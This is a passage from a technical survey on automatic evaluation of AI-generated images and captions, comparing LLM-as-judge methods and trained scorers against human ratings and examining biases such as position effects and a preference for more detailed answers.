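Suppose a user asks for the dog in a photograph to become a cat. The cat looks convincing, but the generator has also changed the room. The judge gives 9 for the edit, 4 for preserving the rest, 8 for naturalness and 6 for freedom from artifacts. The lowest scores are 4 and 6, so the overall score is √(4 × 6), or about 4.9, whereas a plain average of the four would be 6.75. If any of the four scores is zero, the overall score is also zero.

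Taking the minimum makes the overall score more sensitive to ratings that are too low than to ratings that are too high. If the judge wrongly gives 2 for artifacts, the overall score drops to 2.8, but if it wrongly gives 10 for the edit, the score doesn't change.

### The test on ImagenHub

Ku and colleagues compared VIEScore with the human ratings in ImagenHub for 29 generators and seven tasks. One task is generation from a prompt, three are editing tasks, and three are generation tasks that use extra input images, such as a picture of a particular dog. They calculated the Spearman correlation for each generator, then averaged the correlations.

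| Judge | Consistency | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, with one another | .47 | .41 | .45 |
| GPT-4o | .45 | .34 | .40 |
| GPT-4V | .37 | .31 | .33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .33 | .27 | .30 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | .10 | .03 | .09 |
| Qwen-VL | .07 | .02 | .09 |
| BLIP-2 | .05 | −.01 | .06 |
| InstructBLIP | .02 | .01 | .0005 |

GPT-4o agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another, although a scorer could exceed that level of agreement. For images made from a prompt alone, GPT-4V's overall correlation with people's ratings was .46, compared with .47 between people and −.09 for CLIPScore. Each image from a given generator has a different prompt, so CLIPScore may have done badly partly because its cosines aren't comparable across prompts.

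The figures for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP mainly reflect a failure to follow the required format, so they are little help in judging how well those models interpret images. BLIP-2 gave constant zeros for consistency, and it often failed to produce the format, especially for quality. InstructBLIP produced scores for only some of the items on consistency and for none on quality. Ku and colleagues replaced every answer that their program couldn't read with a random number, and random numbers have an expected correlation of zero with anything.

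LLaVA-1.5 followed the instructions and gave reasonable explanations, but its scores clustered around a few numbers. It was also at a disadvantage on tasks with input images, because it accepts only one image at a time and the images had to be joined side by side. That limit can't fully explain its weak results, since its overall correlation was only .14 on images made from a prompt alone.

GPT-4o was weaker on some kinds of editing. When the edit had to insert a particular subject, its overall correlation with people's ratings was .33, compared with .47 between people. Ku and colleagues noticed that judges often missed small changes and treated the original and edited images as identical. But GPT-4o's separate ratings for consistency and quality on this task agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another. The correlations were .48 for consistency, compared with .49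 between people, and .37 for quality, compared with .30. The drop appears only when the two ratings are combined, so it may be better to report them separately.

Adding one worked example to the instruction lowered GPT-4o's correlation from .34 to .12 for quality and from .45 to .43 for consistency. The explanations showed that judges sometimes confused the example images with the image they had to rate. However, Gemini's correlation for quality rose from .27 to .31.

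### Weighting the possible ratings

If a judge writes the same few numbers over and over, many outputs tie. Lee, Park and Kang (2024), in *FLEUR*, addressed this by using the probabilities of the digits. They asked the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 to rate a caption from 0.0 to 1.0. If p_k is the probability that the first decimal is k, and q_k is the probability that the second decimal is k, the score is

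0.1 × (0p₀ + 1p₁ + … + 9p₉) + 0.01 × (0q₀ + 1q₁ + … + 9q₉)

For one caption, LLaVA wrote "0.85". The first decimal had a probability of .38 of being 8, .28 of being 9 and .21 of being 7, and the average of all ten digits, weighted by probability, was 7.71. The same average for the second decimal was 3.47. The score is therefore .771 + .035, or about .81. This approximates the expected rating, because the model calculates the probabilities for the second decimal after it has written the 8, but the second decimal can add at most .09 to the score.

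Weighting improved agreement with people on three of four tests:

| Test | Measure | Written rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert | tau-c | .349 | .530 |
| Composite | tau-c | .589 | .635 |
| Pascal-50S | accuracy | 65.1% | 83.2% |
| Flickr8K-CF | tau-b | .516 | .386 |

Breaking ties at random would create as many discordant pairs as concordant ones on average, so tau-c would stay about the same. The gains on the first two tests must therefore come from information in the probabilities. On Pascal-50S, the written ratings were right on only 26% of the pairs of correct human captions, where guessing would get 50%, so ties evidently counted as errors. Much of the gain on that test may come just from having fewer ties.

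Flickr8K-CF is the exception, probably because people's votes tie on so many pairs and the weighted rating almost never ties, which tau-b penalizes.

On Flickr8K-Expert, InstructBLIP's written rating was 0.5 about 99% of the time, and otherwise 0.8 or 1.0. When Lee and colleagues applied the same method, weighting the digits by their probabilities, its tau-c was .456, not far below CLIPScore's .512. The model can evidently distinguish good captions from bad ones to some extent, even though its written ratings barely vary.

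If a judge's probabilities aren't available, one can ask for the rating several times with some randomness and average the answers. With LLaVA, taking more samples increased agreement with people, but even 20 samples gave less agreement than using the probabilities.

The wording of the scale also affects which numbers the judge writes. LLaVA wrote a number more often when the instruction described what that number meant. Describing more points on the scale tended to improve the written ratings, but the weighted rating did best with descriptions of only 0.0 and 1.0.

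### Asking for reasons first

*G-VEval* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to score captions from 0 to 100. The instruction sets out the criteria and a series of steps, such as examining the image and checking how well the caption covers its main content. GPT-4o has to write its reasons before the score. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gives each one after writing its reasons. If the probabilities are .3 for 70, .6 for 80 and .1 for 90, the final score is 78.

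Without references, G-VEval reached a tau-c of .597 on Flickr8K-Expert, compared with .530 for FLEUR. On Flickr8K-CF the two were practically equal, with a tau-b of .387 and .386. Tong and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time on Flickr8K-Expert:

| Version | tau-b | tau-c |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | .604 | .586 |
| Written score, without weighting | .591 | .548 |
| Scale of 1 to 5 | .544 | .525 |
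| No reasons before the score | .524 | .269 |
| No evaluation steps | .502 | .484 |

The steps, the reasons and the finer scale all mattered more than the weighting. Without reasons, tau-c fell much further than tau-b, which suggests that GPT-4o gave many captions the same score. However, in these comparisons GPT-4o saw reference captions instead of the image, so the effects may differ when it judges from the image.

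Other studies found less benefit from reasoning. When Lee and colleagues asked LLaVA to explain before scoring, its agreement with people stayed about the same. *DEPICT* found that reasoning before a yes-or-no answer lowered the correlation with human ratings. Reasoning may help more when the judge chooses a number from a long scale, but no study here compares the two kinds of answer on the same model and images.

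The reasons are also less useful as a check on the score than they seem. FLEUR prompts for them after the model has given the score, and they can change to fit it. For a caption that wrongly described a woman as wearing a blue headscarf and a blue sweater, LLaVA's explanation for a score of .75 was that the caption described her clothes accurately, while its explanation for a score of .59 was that she wasn't wearing those clothes.

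Ratings take longer to compute than similarity scores. FLEUR took about 0.7 seconds per caption on a consumer graphics card, while CLIPScore took less than 0.02. Tong and colleagues also point out that an update to GPT-4o could change its scores, and the same applies to other judges that run on a company's servers.

### Comparing two outputs directly

Rating each output separately is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model compares two outputs for the same input and selects the better one, so it doesn't need to use a scale consistently. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests judges on both, and on ranking a whole batch at once.

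Pairwise judging takes more work than rating when there are many generators. Ten images for one prompt need ten ratings, but comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A comparison also doesn't show whether either image is any good.

To compare two image generators, *Draw and Tell* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5.5 two images side by side, one from each generator, made from the same prompt and random seed. The model isn't told which generator made which image, and the sides are random. It picks the better image, rates both from 0 to 10 and explains its reasoning in up to three sentences. Each pair goes to a new session so that earlier pairs can't influence the choice.

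Randomising which side each image appears on keeps a preference for one side from consistently favouring one generator, but it doesn't make individual choices reliable. In *VisionQ* (2026), judges compared cropped outputs of computer-vision methods on a stated criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of 21 judges, at 68.6% compared with 32.2% for guessing, but it chose the same crop in every order on only 64.7% of questions. The small model Gemma-4-E4B did so on 20.4%, not far above the 13.8% expected from random choices. Average accuracy hardly depended on the order, so testing a single order would not have revealed the problem. Taking the most common choice across orders didn't solve it, and lowered accuracy for five of the six judges tested this way.

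Judges also tend to report a difference where people don't. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three models which of two images expressed a value more strongly. The majority answer was "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs among people, but for only 5 among the models. On the other 30 pairs, where most people chose an image, the models' majority choice matched theirs 22 times.

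The models agreed with one another on 74% of judgments, while people agreed with one another on only 54%. The models' higher agreement didn't make them more accurate. Their majority vote had a kappa of .15 with the human majority, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best single judge, a Gemini model, reached .30. The strength of a value is more subjective than whether an image matches its prompt, so agreement may be better on ordinary prompts. Still, anyone who uses pairwise judging should allow ties and check how often the judge declares them.

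### Ratings by the models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models come closer to people, at least on some criteria. Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026), in *VIF-Bench*, tested generators that have to combine several input images and also follow visual instructions, such as boxes for the layout and arrows for the direction of the light. Judges rated each image on six criteria, using a ten-point scale. On 168 of the images, the researchers compared the judges with human raters. The table shows Pearson correlations:

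| Criterion | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following visual instructions | .76 | .53 | .61 | .75 |
| Following the text | .72 | .69 | .64 | .63 |
| Scene coherence | .53 | .48 | .51 | .58 |
| Visual quality | .57 | .49 | .49 | .57 |
| Average of all six | .78 | .74 | .73 | .80 |

GPT-5 agreed with people on visual instructions as well as people agreed with one another, while the other two judges did much worse. All three did worse on coherence and quality, but people also agreed less on these criteria. Every judge slightly exceeded the level of agreement between people on following the text.

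The generators varied widely in quality, with average scores for following the text ranging from 2.5 to 6.8, which probably raised these correlations. Ratings from different judges also aren't interchangeable. For scene coherence, GPT-5 gave the generator FLUX.1 Kontext an average of 4.5 and Gemini gave it 6.1, although both judges ranked the eight generators in the same order overall.

Two other studies used more recent models as judges. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed AI-generated images more accurately than the best human rater in the comparison. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced the rating with a checklist of yes-or-no items. On 5,924 of these decisions, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 each agreed with people about 85% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B agreed 80% of the time. Gemini's kappa was .64, which implies that chance would have produced about 59%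 agreement.

### Training a judge on human ratings

The judges so far had no special training for the task. Du, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *VIEScore2*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 38,000 examples, many of them with human ratings or human markings of defects. The resulting model, VIEScore2, rates an image and lists the faulty cells in a 16-by-16 grid laid over it. The table gives Spearman correlations with people's overall ratings, leaving out two of the smaller tasks:

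| Images | Number | Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | VIEScore2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | .373 | .437 | .491 | .601 |
| RichHF | 400 | .456 | .470 | .515 | .692 |
| EvalMuse | 200 | .473 | .655 | .535 | .803 |
| Generation from a prompt | 50 | .570 | .623 | .531 | .589 |
| Editing from text | 50 | .066 | .590 | .686 | .429 |
| Editing with one extra image | 50 | .393 | .253 | .404 | .403 |
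| Editing with several extra images | 50 | −.290 | .684 | .677 | .417 |

VIEScore2 has the highest correlation overall, mainly because of its results on RichHF and EvalMuse, which supply two thirds of the images. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on two of the three editing tasks. These figures are imprecise because there are only 50 images per task. The 95% interval is roughly .17 to .63 for a correlation of .43, and .50 to .81 for one of .69.

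VIEScore2 also had an advantage from its training data. Du and colleagues kept the test images out of training, but all 900 come from datasets that also supplied training ratings. Such an advantage can be large. FGA-BLIP2, introduced together with EvalMuse, reached .918 on EvalMuse but only .452 on RichHF. The two datasets' ratings also measure different things, since EvalMuse covers only alignment, while the overall rating for RichHF includes perceptual quality.

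Du and colleagues got a less favourable result in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of generated images and 1,000 pairs of edited images that experts had compared. Each model rated the images separately, and its higher-rated image counted as its choice, with ties counted as half correct. VIEScore2 scored 57.4% on generated images and 54.7% on edits. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.6% and 57.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 61.4% and 61.9%. So the training that raised the pooled correlation from .37 to .60 hardly helped the model choose between two images, and may have made it worse at choosing between edits.

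Part of the problem was that VIEScore2 gave both images the same score in 415 of the generated pairs and 494 of the edited pairs. Among the pairs without ties, it ranked about 63% of the generated pairs and 59% of the edited pairs correctly. Weighting the possible scores by their probabilities, as FLEUR does, would break most of these ties, but not necessarily in favor of the better image.

Even recent models sometimes fail to give a usable rating. In the test on 900 images, Du and colleagues couldn't read 154 of GPT-5.6 Terra's scores. Its correlation was .402 when they excluded those images and .357 when they replaced each missing score with the middle of the scale. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many ratings failed and how they handled them.

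A judge can also rate an image accurately without locating its faults. Du and colleagues measured the overlap between the grid cells a judge listed and those people had marked, as a share of all the cells in either set. On RichHF, the average overlap was .30 for VIEScore2, .17 for Claude Opus 5.5, .16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and .05 for Gemini 3 Flash, even though Gemini's ratings had agreed with people's better than Sol's had. The unfamiliar grid format may explain some of this, as the rating format did for BLIP-2.

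## Choosing the model: correlations across model families

One scorer may agree with people better than another because it uses a better model, computes the score from the model in a better way, or was trained on human ratings. New scorers often change more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the improvement.

The table below gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of alignment on three widely used datasets. *DEPICT* ran several procedures on the same models, and took the figures for the trained scorers, CLIP and BLIP-2 from earlier papers. ImageReward and PickScore were trained on people's judgments of generated images. Han, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *EvalMuse-40K*, trained FGA-BLIP2 on human ratings, and Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, trained DynEval-4B on the judgments of a larger model.

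| Procedure or trained scorer | Model | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | .168 | .300 | .057 |
| BLIP-2's own score | BLIP-2 | .273 | .429 | .143 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | .553 | .695 | .483 |
| DSG | Qwen3-VL-4B | .437 | .610 | .489 |
| Soft-TIFA | Qwen3-VL-4B | .418 | .667 | .528 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | .628 | .658 | .607 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3-VL-4B | .630 | .691 | .607 |
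| DSG | Qwen3.5-27B | .549 | .673 | .594 |
| Soft-TIFA | Qwen3.5-27B | .546 | .762 | .636 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | .698 | .737 | .656 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | .720 | .780 | .667 |
| ImageReward | BLIP, trained | .340 | .621 | .275 |
| PickScore | CLIP, trained | .354 | .428 | .392 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | BLIP-2, trained | .564 | .760 | .512 |
| DynEval-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | .595 | .802 | .546 |

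These correlations pool images made for different prompts, so they don't measure how well a scorer ranks two images made for the same prompt.

### One model, several procedures

InstructBLIP correlated with human ratings much better in one study than in another. Ku and colleagues asked it for ratings, which had an overall correlation of .0005 with human ratings. Lin and colleagues instead used the probability it assigned to "Yes", as VQAScore does, and got a Pearson correlation of .44 on 527 GenAI-Bench prompts, close to CLIP-FlanT5's .47.

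The figure is near zero mostly because InstructBLIP failed to write its ratings in the required format, whereas the probability of "Yes" can be computed for every image regardless of what the model would write. InstructBLIP's training also included many short-answer questions about images, but nothing like a ten-point scale for artifacts.

The two studies used different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison. Ku and colleagues included image editing and perceptual quality, and averaged correlations calculated separately for each generator. Lin and colleagues tested only how well images matched their prompts, and pooled the generators. InstructBLIP might judge edits badly whether or not the generators are pooled.

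Lin and colleagues had GPT-4V rate the images in TIFA160 using VIEScore's instructions. Its ratings had a pairwise accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 70.1% for InstructBLIP's probabilities and 66.4% for LLaVA-1.5's. On Winoground, however, GPT-4V's ratings got a group score of 34.5, higher than the 28.5 for InstructBLIP's probabilities. A good scoring procedure can therefore put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one on some tests, but not all.

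*DEPICT* controls for the choice of model by using Qwen3.5-27B for every method. On GenAI-Bench, DSG and Soft-TIFA, which both ask separate questions, had correlations of .549 and .546. VQAScore, which asks a single question, reached .698, and DEPICT, which combines the two approaches, reached .720. The 95% interval for DEPICT's lead over VQAScore is .016 to .028, so the lead is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

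On TIFA160, Soft-TIFA (.762) instead beat VQAScore (.737), perhaps because the original raters' instructions also focused on separate elements. DEPICT again had the highest correlation on TIFA160 and RichHF, but on both datasets the interval for its lead over the best alternative includes zero.

Much of DEPICT's advantage comes from averaging two scores with different errors. On GenAI-Bench, VQAScore and the score from DEPICT's separate questions rank 19% of image pairs in opposite orders. VQAScore is right on 53% of those pairs and the score from the questions on 47%, but their average is right on 60%. Averaging VQAScore with Soft-TIFA works well on TIFA160 (.780) and RichHF (.675), but it doesn't improve on VQAScore for GenAI-Bench. It also lowers accuracy on NegBench from 84.7% to 62.2%, because Soft-TIFA always treats "yes" as the correct answer.

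DSG is also less useful when most of the images are good. On the three datasets, it gave 31% to 41% of images a perfect score of 1, so it couldn't rank those images against one another.

Two procedures can also produce very different scores from the same model. *JoLT* (2026), a study of high-resolution image generation, compared nine alignment scores on images from 200 prompts. DSG, VQAScore and TIT-Score all used Qwen3.6-27B. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of scores was .245, and only variants of the same method correlated strongly. The images came from four methods and four modified versions, so they may have differed too little for any score to rank them reliably. Still, a researcher who reported only one of these scores could have reached a different conclusion with another. *JoLT* relies on a user study for its main claims about alignment.

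### Newer and larger models

Changing the model can matter as much as changing the procedure. With VQAScore, replacing CLIP-FlanT5 with Qwen3-VL-4B raised the correlation on GenAI-Bench from .553 to .628 and on RichHF from .483 to .607, even though the newer model has about a third as many parameters. But on TIFA160 it fell from .695 to .658.

Switching from CLIP-FlanT5 to Qwen3.5-27B raises VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench by .145. With Qwen3.5-27B, switching from Soft-TIFA to VQAScore raises the correlation by .152. CLIP-FlanT5, a 2024 model, does as well with VQAScore's single question (.553) as the much newer Qwen3.5-27B does with DSG (.549).

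The next table shows the eleven Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models that *DEPICT* compared. The number before "B" in a model's name is its parameter count in billions, except in Gemma-4-E4B, a small variant with a different architecture. The first three columns give VQAScore's Spearman correlations, and the fourth gives its group score on Winoground. The last column gives DEPICT's correlation on GenAI-Bench.

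| Model | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Winoground | DEPICT, GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .695 | .705 | .616 | 66.2 | .706 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | .701 | .702 | .658 | 71.3 | .702 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | .698 | .737 | .656 | 75.5 | .720 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | .723 | .752 | .657 | 76.7 | .734 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | .659 | .680 | .527 | 63.2 | .690 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | .623 | .653 | .558 | 31.0 | .627 |
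| InternVL3.5-8B | .644 | .693 | .597 | 31.8 | .655 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | .658 | .681 | .572 | 40.7 | .671 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | .617 | .694 | .519 | 33.5 | .611 |
| Gemma-4-12B | .462 | .496 | .369 | 19.8 | .428 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .701 | .697 | .555 | 72.8 | .700 |

Model size matters less than one might expect. Qwen3.5-4B nearly matches the 27B version on GenAI-Bench, and it beats InternVL3.5-14B in every column despite having less than a third of the parameters. But the larger Qwen models have a clear advantage on Winoground, so a small model may be good enough for ordinary prompts but not for prompts that depend on who is doing what to whom.

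A single dataset isn't enough to choose between model families. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B have nearly equal correlations on GenAI-Bench, but Gemma's is .10 lower on RichHF. Gemma-4-12B has the lowest correlation in every column, below even the smaller Gemma model. This may be because it has no separate image encoder, but one model is too little evidence to conclude that.

The newest Qwen model in the comparison is worse than its predecessors. Between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, VQAScore's correlation falls from .723 to .659 on GenAI-Bench and from .657 to .527 on RichHF, and the Winoground group score falls by more than 13 points. DEPICT's correlation falls less on GenAI-Bench, from .734 to .690.

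*DEPICT* doesn't identify the cause. All these tests had models answer without reasoning first, which could disadvantage a model whose training relied more on reasoning before answering. Whatever the cause, a newer version needs testing before it replaces an older one, and scores from the two versions shouldn't go on the same leaderboard.

In methods that ask separate questions, each model in this comparison wrote its own, so changing the model changed the questions as well as the answers. This may explain some odd results, such as Soft-TIFA's correlation on RichHF being higher with Qwen3.5-4B (.655) than with the 9B (.585) or 27B (.636) version. Giving all the models the same questions would be a fairer test of how well they interpret images.

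### Training on human ratings

Training on ratings can considerably improve an older model. BLIP-2's own score had a correlation of .273 on GenAI-Bench, while FGA-BLIP2, a version trained on ratings, reached .564. The gains on TIFA160 and RichHF were even larger, although its training data included neither dataset.

Han and colleagues collected 40,000 images made by 20 generators from 4,000 prompts. Three to six people rated how well each image matched its prompt and marked whether it showed each element of the prompt. Han and colleagues then trained a version of BLIP-2, already tuned for retrieving images and captions, on three quarters of the data. The model predicts the overall score from its image queries and each element's score from the corresponding words in the prompt.

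The loss adds up the errors in the overall score, in the element scores and in the choice of which words matter, with the last two counting a tenth as much as the first. Han and colleagues multiply the total by e^σ, where σ measures how much the ratings vary between images made from the same prompt. The factor is 1 when all the images for a prompt have the same rating, and about 2.7 when σ is 1. It is meant to keep the model from learning mainly which prompts are hard. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the factor made little difference to the pooled correlation, which was .774 with it and .771 without it.

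FGA-BLIP2's advantage is much smaller outside that dataset. Its correlation was .29 higher than that of VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 on the held-out prompts, but .01 higher on GenAI-Bench, .07 on TIFA160 and .03 on RichHF. Its training therefore improved its scoring of alignment in general, but much of the gain is specific to that dataset's raters and images.

When Han and colleagues averaged people's marks for the separate elements, the average correlated at .727 with people's overall ratings. FGA-BLIP2's overall score correlated at .774, even though the model had to infer from the image what was right and wrong. It had probably learned how these raters weigh different mistakes, and another group of raters might weigh them differently.

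The training images also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer generators may make different mistakes. Marjit and colleagues tested scorers on images that four newer generators made from GenEval 2's prompts. FGA-BLIP2's correlation was .387, while VQAScore's was .622. FGA-BLIP2 was ahead on two of three other recent benchmarks and slightly behind on the third. Only one person labelled each image, so these correlations are rougher than those from datasets with several raters.

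ImageReward and PickScore did worse than FGA-BLIP2 on all three datasets in the first table. Both learned largely from people's choices between images, which may partly reflect how the images look. Han and colleagues point out that learning to order images for one prompt doesn't teach a model to give scores that are comparable across prompts. The pooled correlations may therefore understate how well ImageReward chooses between two images. HPSv2, also trained on people's preferences, had a correlation of only .137 on GenAI-Bench, below CLIPScore's .168, so training on human judgments doesn't help much if they concern a different quality.

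#### Learning from a larger model

Marjit and colleagues avoided collecting human ratings for DynEval by using Qwen3-VL-235B as a teacher. They had 36 generators produce 500,000 images, giving harder prompts to more capable generators so the images would contain informative mistakes. The teacher generated questions about alignment and image quality, answered them and scored each answer from 1 to 5. After removing images with a perfect score, Marjit and colleagues trained smaller models on the remaining 250,000.

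The teacher model was chosen because it gave the lowest average scores of six candidates. A strict teacher penalises more mistakes, but it may also penalise images that people consider correct. Comparing the candidates' scores with human ratings would have been a better test.

DynEval-4B's correlation on TIFA160 rose from .687 with 50,000 training examples to .800 with 250,000. DEPICT reached .691 using the same Qwen3-VL-4B model without training, so training gave a clear advantage on TIFA160 only with more than 100,000 examples.

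On GenAI-Bench and RichHF, asking Qwen3-VL-4B one question without further training (VQAScore) worked better than training it (DynEval-4B). VQAScore's correlations were .628 and .607, compared with .595 and .546 for DynEval-4B. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DynEval because half of its score measures image quality, while the human ratings measure alignment. DynEval beat Soft-TIFA, which also uses separate questions, by .18 on GenAI-Bench with the same underlying model.

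Marjit and colleagues reported that DynEval outperformed VQAScore on GenAI-Bench, but the VQAScore figure they used came from CLIP-FlanT5, an older model than DynEval's. At least part of the difference comes from the newer model, so the comparison overstates the effect of DynEval's training.

#### The cost of a trained scorer

Moving FGA-BLIP2 to a better model requires repeating the training and checking the result, whereas VQAScore only needs the new model. The training ratings also determine which quality a trained scorer measures and which kinds of mistakes it was trained on. Changing either may require new ratings or, for DynEval, new judgments from a larger model.

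Training a scorer can still be worthwhile for a stable task. Han and colleagues trained FGA-BLIP2 on a single GPU, and it is much smaller than the newer general models.

Training seems to transfer better between caption datasets. *EXPERT* (2025) trained a model to score captions and write structured explanations, using ratings from the Polaris and Nebula datasets. The model had the best results among reference-free scorers on every dataset tested except Pascal-50S, and it equalled or beat GPT-4o on all except Composite. *EXPERT* attributes GPT-4o's lower scores partly to limited access to its token probabilities, so part of the gap may come from the procedure rather than GPT-4o itself.

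*BEiTScore* (2026) got still better results from a small model that processes the image and caption together. It beat VQAScore, FLEUR and EXPERT on nearly all of six caption benchmarks, sometimes beating EXPERT by more than seven points of correlation. But leaving out one stage of its training hardly changed these results. *BEiTScore* suggests that the benchmarks mostly test whether a short caption matches the image overall, so they may not show which scorer is best for long, detailed captions.

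### Choosing for a particular use

For images made from ordinary prompts, VQAScore with a recent open model is a sensible starting point and takes little compute. Qwen3.5-4B gives nearly the same correlation on GenAI-Bench as the 27B version, so a larger model is worth the extra compute mainly if the prompts depend on complicated relations between objects.

DEPICT's advantage is larger on difficult prompts. With Qwen3.5-27B, its correlation on GenAI-Bench prompts that needed only basic skills was .698, compared with .685 for VQAScore and .661 for Soft-TIFA. On prompts that involved counting, comparison or logic, the correlations were .646 for DEPICT, .607 for VQAScore and .357 for Soft-TIFA. DEPICT needs about 13 passes per image on this benchmark, but only about six or seven for each additional image of the same prompt.

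The accuracy needed also depends on how the score will be used. Liang and colleagues tested a method that reasons step by step before scoring alignment. Its scores correlated at .91 with people's ranking of sixteen generators, but its AUROC on pairs of images was only .75. A scorer that needs little compute may be good enough for a leaderboard, while choosing the best image for each prompt justifies using more. Evaluating edits or perceptual quality calls instead for a judge with instructions specific to that task.

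A paid model isn't necessarily more accurate than an open one. *Blending Concepts* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 with five trained annotators on 200 images meant to express visual metaphors. On multiple-choice questions, both models scored above 80% in balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight. On a scale of 1 to 5, Qwen's ratings differed from the annotators' by less than 0.8 points on average. That could still be a large error if most of the annotators' ratings were close together, but Qwen agreed with them about as well as GPT-5.4 did, or better. An open model also provides the probabilities that VQAScore and DEPICT need.

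Finding out what is wrong with an image requires a separate question about each element, but many of the answers will be wrong. On Han and colleagues' held-out prompts, FGA-BLIP2 judged 76.8% of individual elements correctly. The best method not trained on ratings asked Qwen2-VL each question in a positive and a negative form and got 68.2%. A newer model may do better, but for now it is safer to rank images by VQAScore or DEPICT and use the separate answers to decide which details a person should check.

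## Checking whether the judge looks at the image

A judge can often agree with people without using the image. Capable models tend to write fluent, detailed answers, and those answers also tend to be right, so a judge that rewards detail will often pick the answer people prefer. It goes wrong when a detailed answer describes something that isn't in the image. If a benchmark has few such cases, the judge can still have high average accuracy.

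Most of the evidence comes from judges that evaluate answers to questions about images, but captions carry the same risk, because a caption can also be detailed and wrong. When a judge compares two images generated from the same prompt, the text is the same for both and can't bias the choice, but the order of the images still can.

### Removing the image

One test is to withhold the image and see whether the judge's agreement with people falls. Tam, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *VisTW*, did this with answers to 131 questions about photographs taken in Taiwan, such as pictures of menus and metro maps. Several models rated the answers from 0 to 10. The Spearman correlation between the average of their ratings and human ratings was .8463 with the images and .8466 without them.

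This doesn't show that the judges ignored the photographs. In both conditions, they also saw the correct answer, written by the person who took the picture, so they could compare one text with another. Answering the questions did require the images, since Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored an average of 5.92 with the photographs and 2.35 without. The human answer evidently gave the judges most of what they needed from the picture. *VisTW* therefore tests judging with a reference, and its results are little evidence about judges that have none.

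In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed the image and supplied no reference answer. The judges chose between two answers to a question about an image, on 7,756 pairs from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of the pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models, adding the image changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.9 percentage points. On VL-RewardBench, a harder set of 1,247 pairs, adding the image raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points.

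### Preferring the more informative answer

In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name couldn't be determined.

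To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning that it added more explanations, facts or context beyond a minimal reply. They didn't show GPT-4o the image and told it to ignore correctness. On samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, its choices matched people's 91% and 94% of the time. They then calculated each judge's accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer and pairs in which people preferred the less informative one. The last two columns show the results with BIRCH, their proposed remedy.

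| Judge | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | More informative, with BIRCH | Less informative, with BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 90.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 83.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 82.9% | 46.2% |
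| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 71.9% | 44.4% |

Without BIRCH, every judge did worse than chance when people preferred the less informative answer. Such pairs make up only 32% of the benchmark, so the judges' overall accuracy still looked respectable. Always picking the more informative answer would have been right 68% of the time, slightly more often than any of the eight judges tested. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to about 55%.

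Part of the gap may come from difficulty, since pairs in which the richer answer is wrong may contain subtler errors. But difficulty alone can't easily explain accuracy as low as 26%, because random guessing should get about half of these pairs right.

BIRCH first has the judge correct both answers against the image, removing claims the image doesn't support. The judge then merges the corrected answers into one text and compares the original answers with it. In a simpler version, the judge wrote its own answer and used that as the reference. This lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%, because the judge rejected true details that its own answer had left out. BIRCH avoids this by starting from the details in the two original answers, and raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%. Across the eight judges and two benchmarks, the gains ranged from about 2.6 to 9.8 points.

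The remedy roughly doubles the time per judgment, and much of the bias remains. GPT-4o is still right on fewer than half of the pairs in which people prefer the less informative answer. Sometimes the judge carries an error into the merged text. In other cases the merged text is accurate, but the judge still prefers the more informative answer.

### Changing parts of the input

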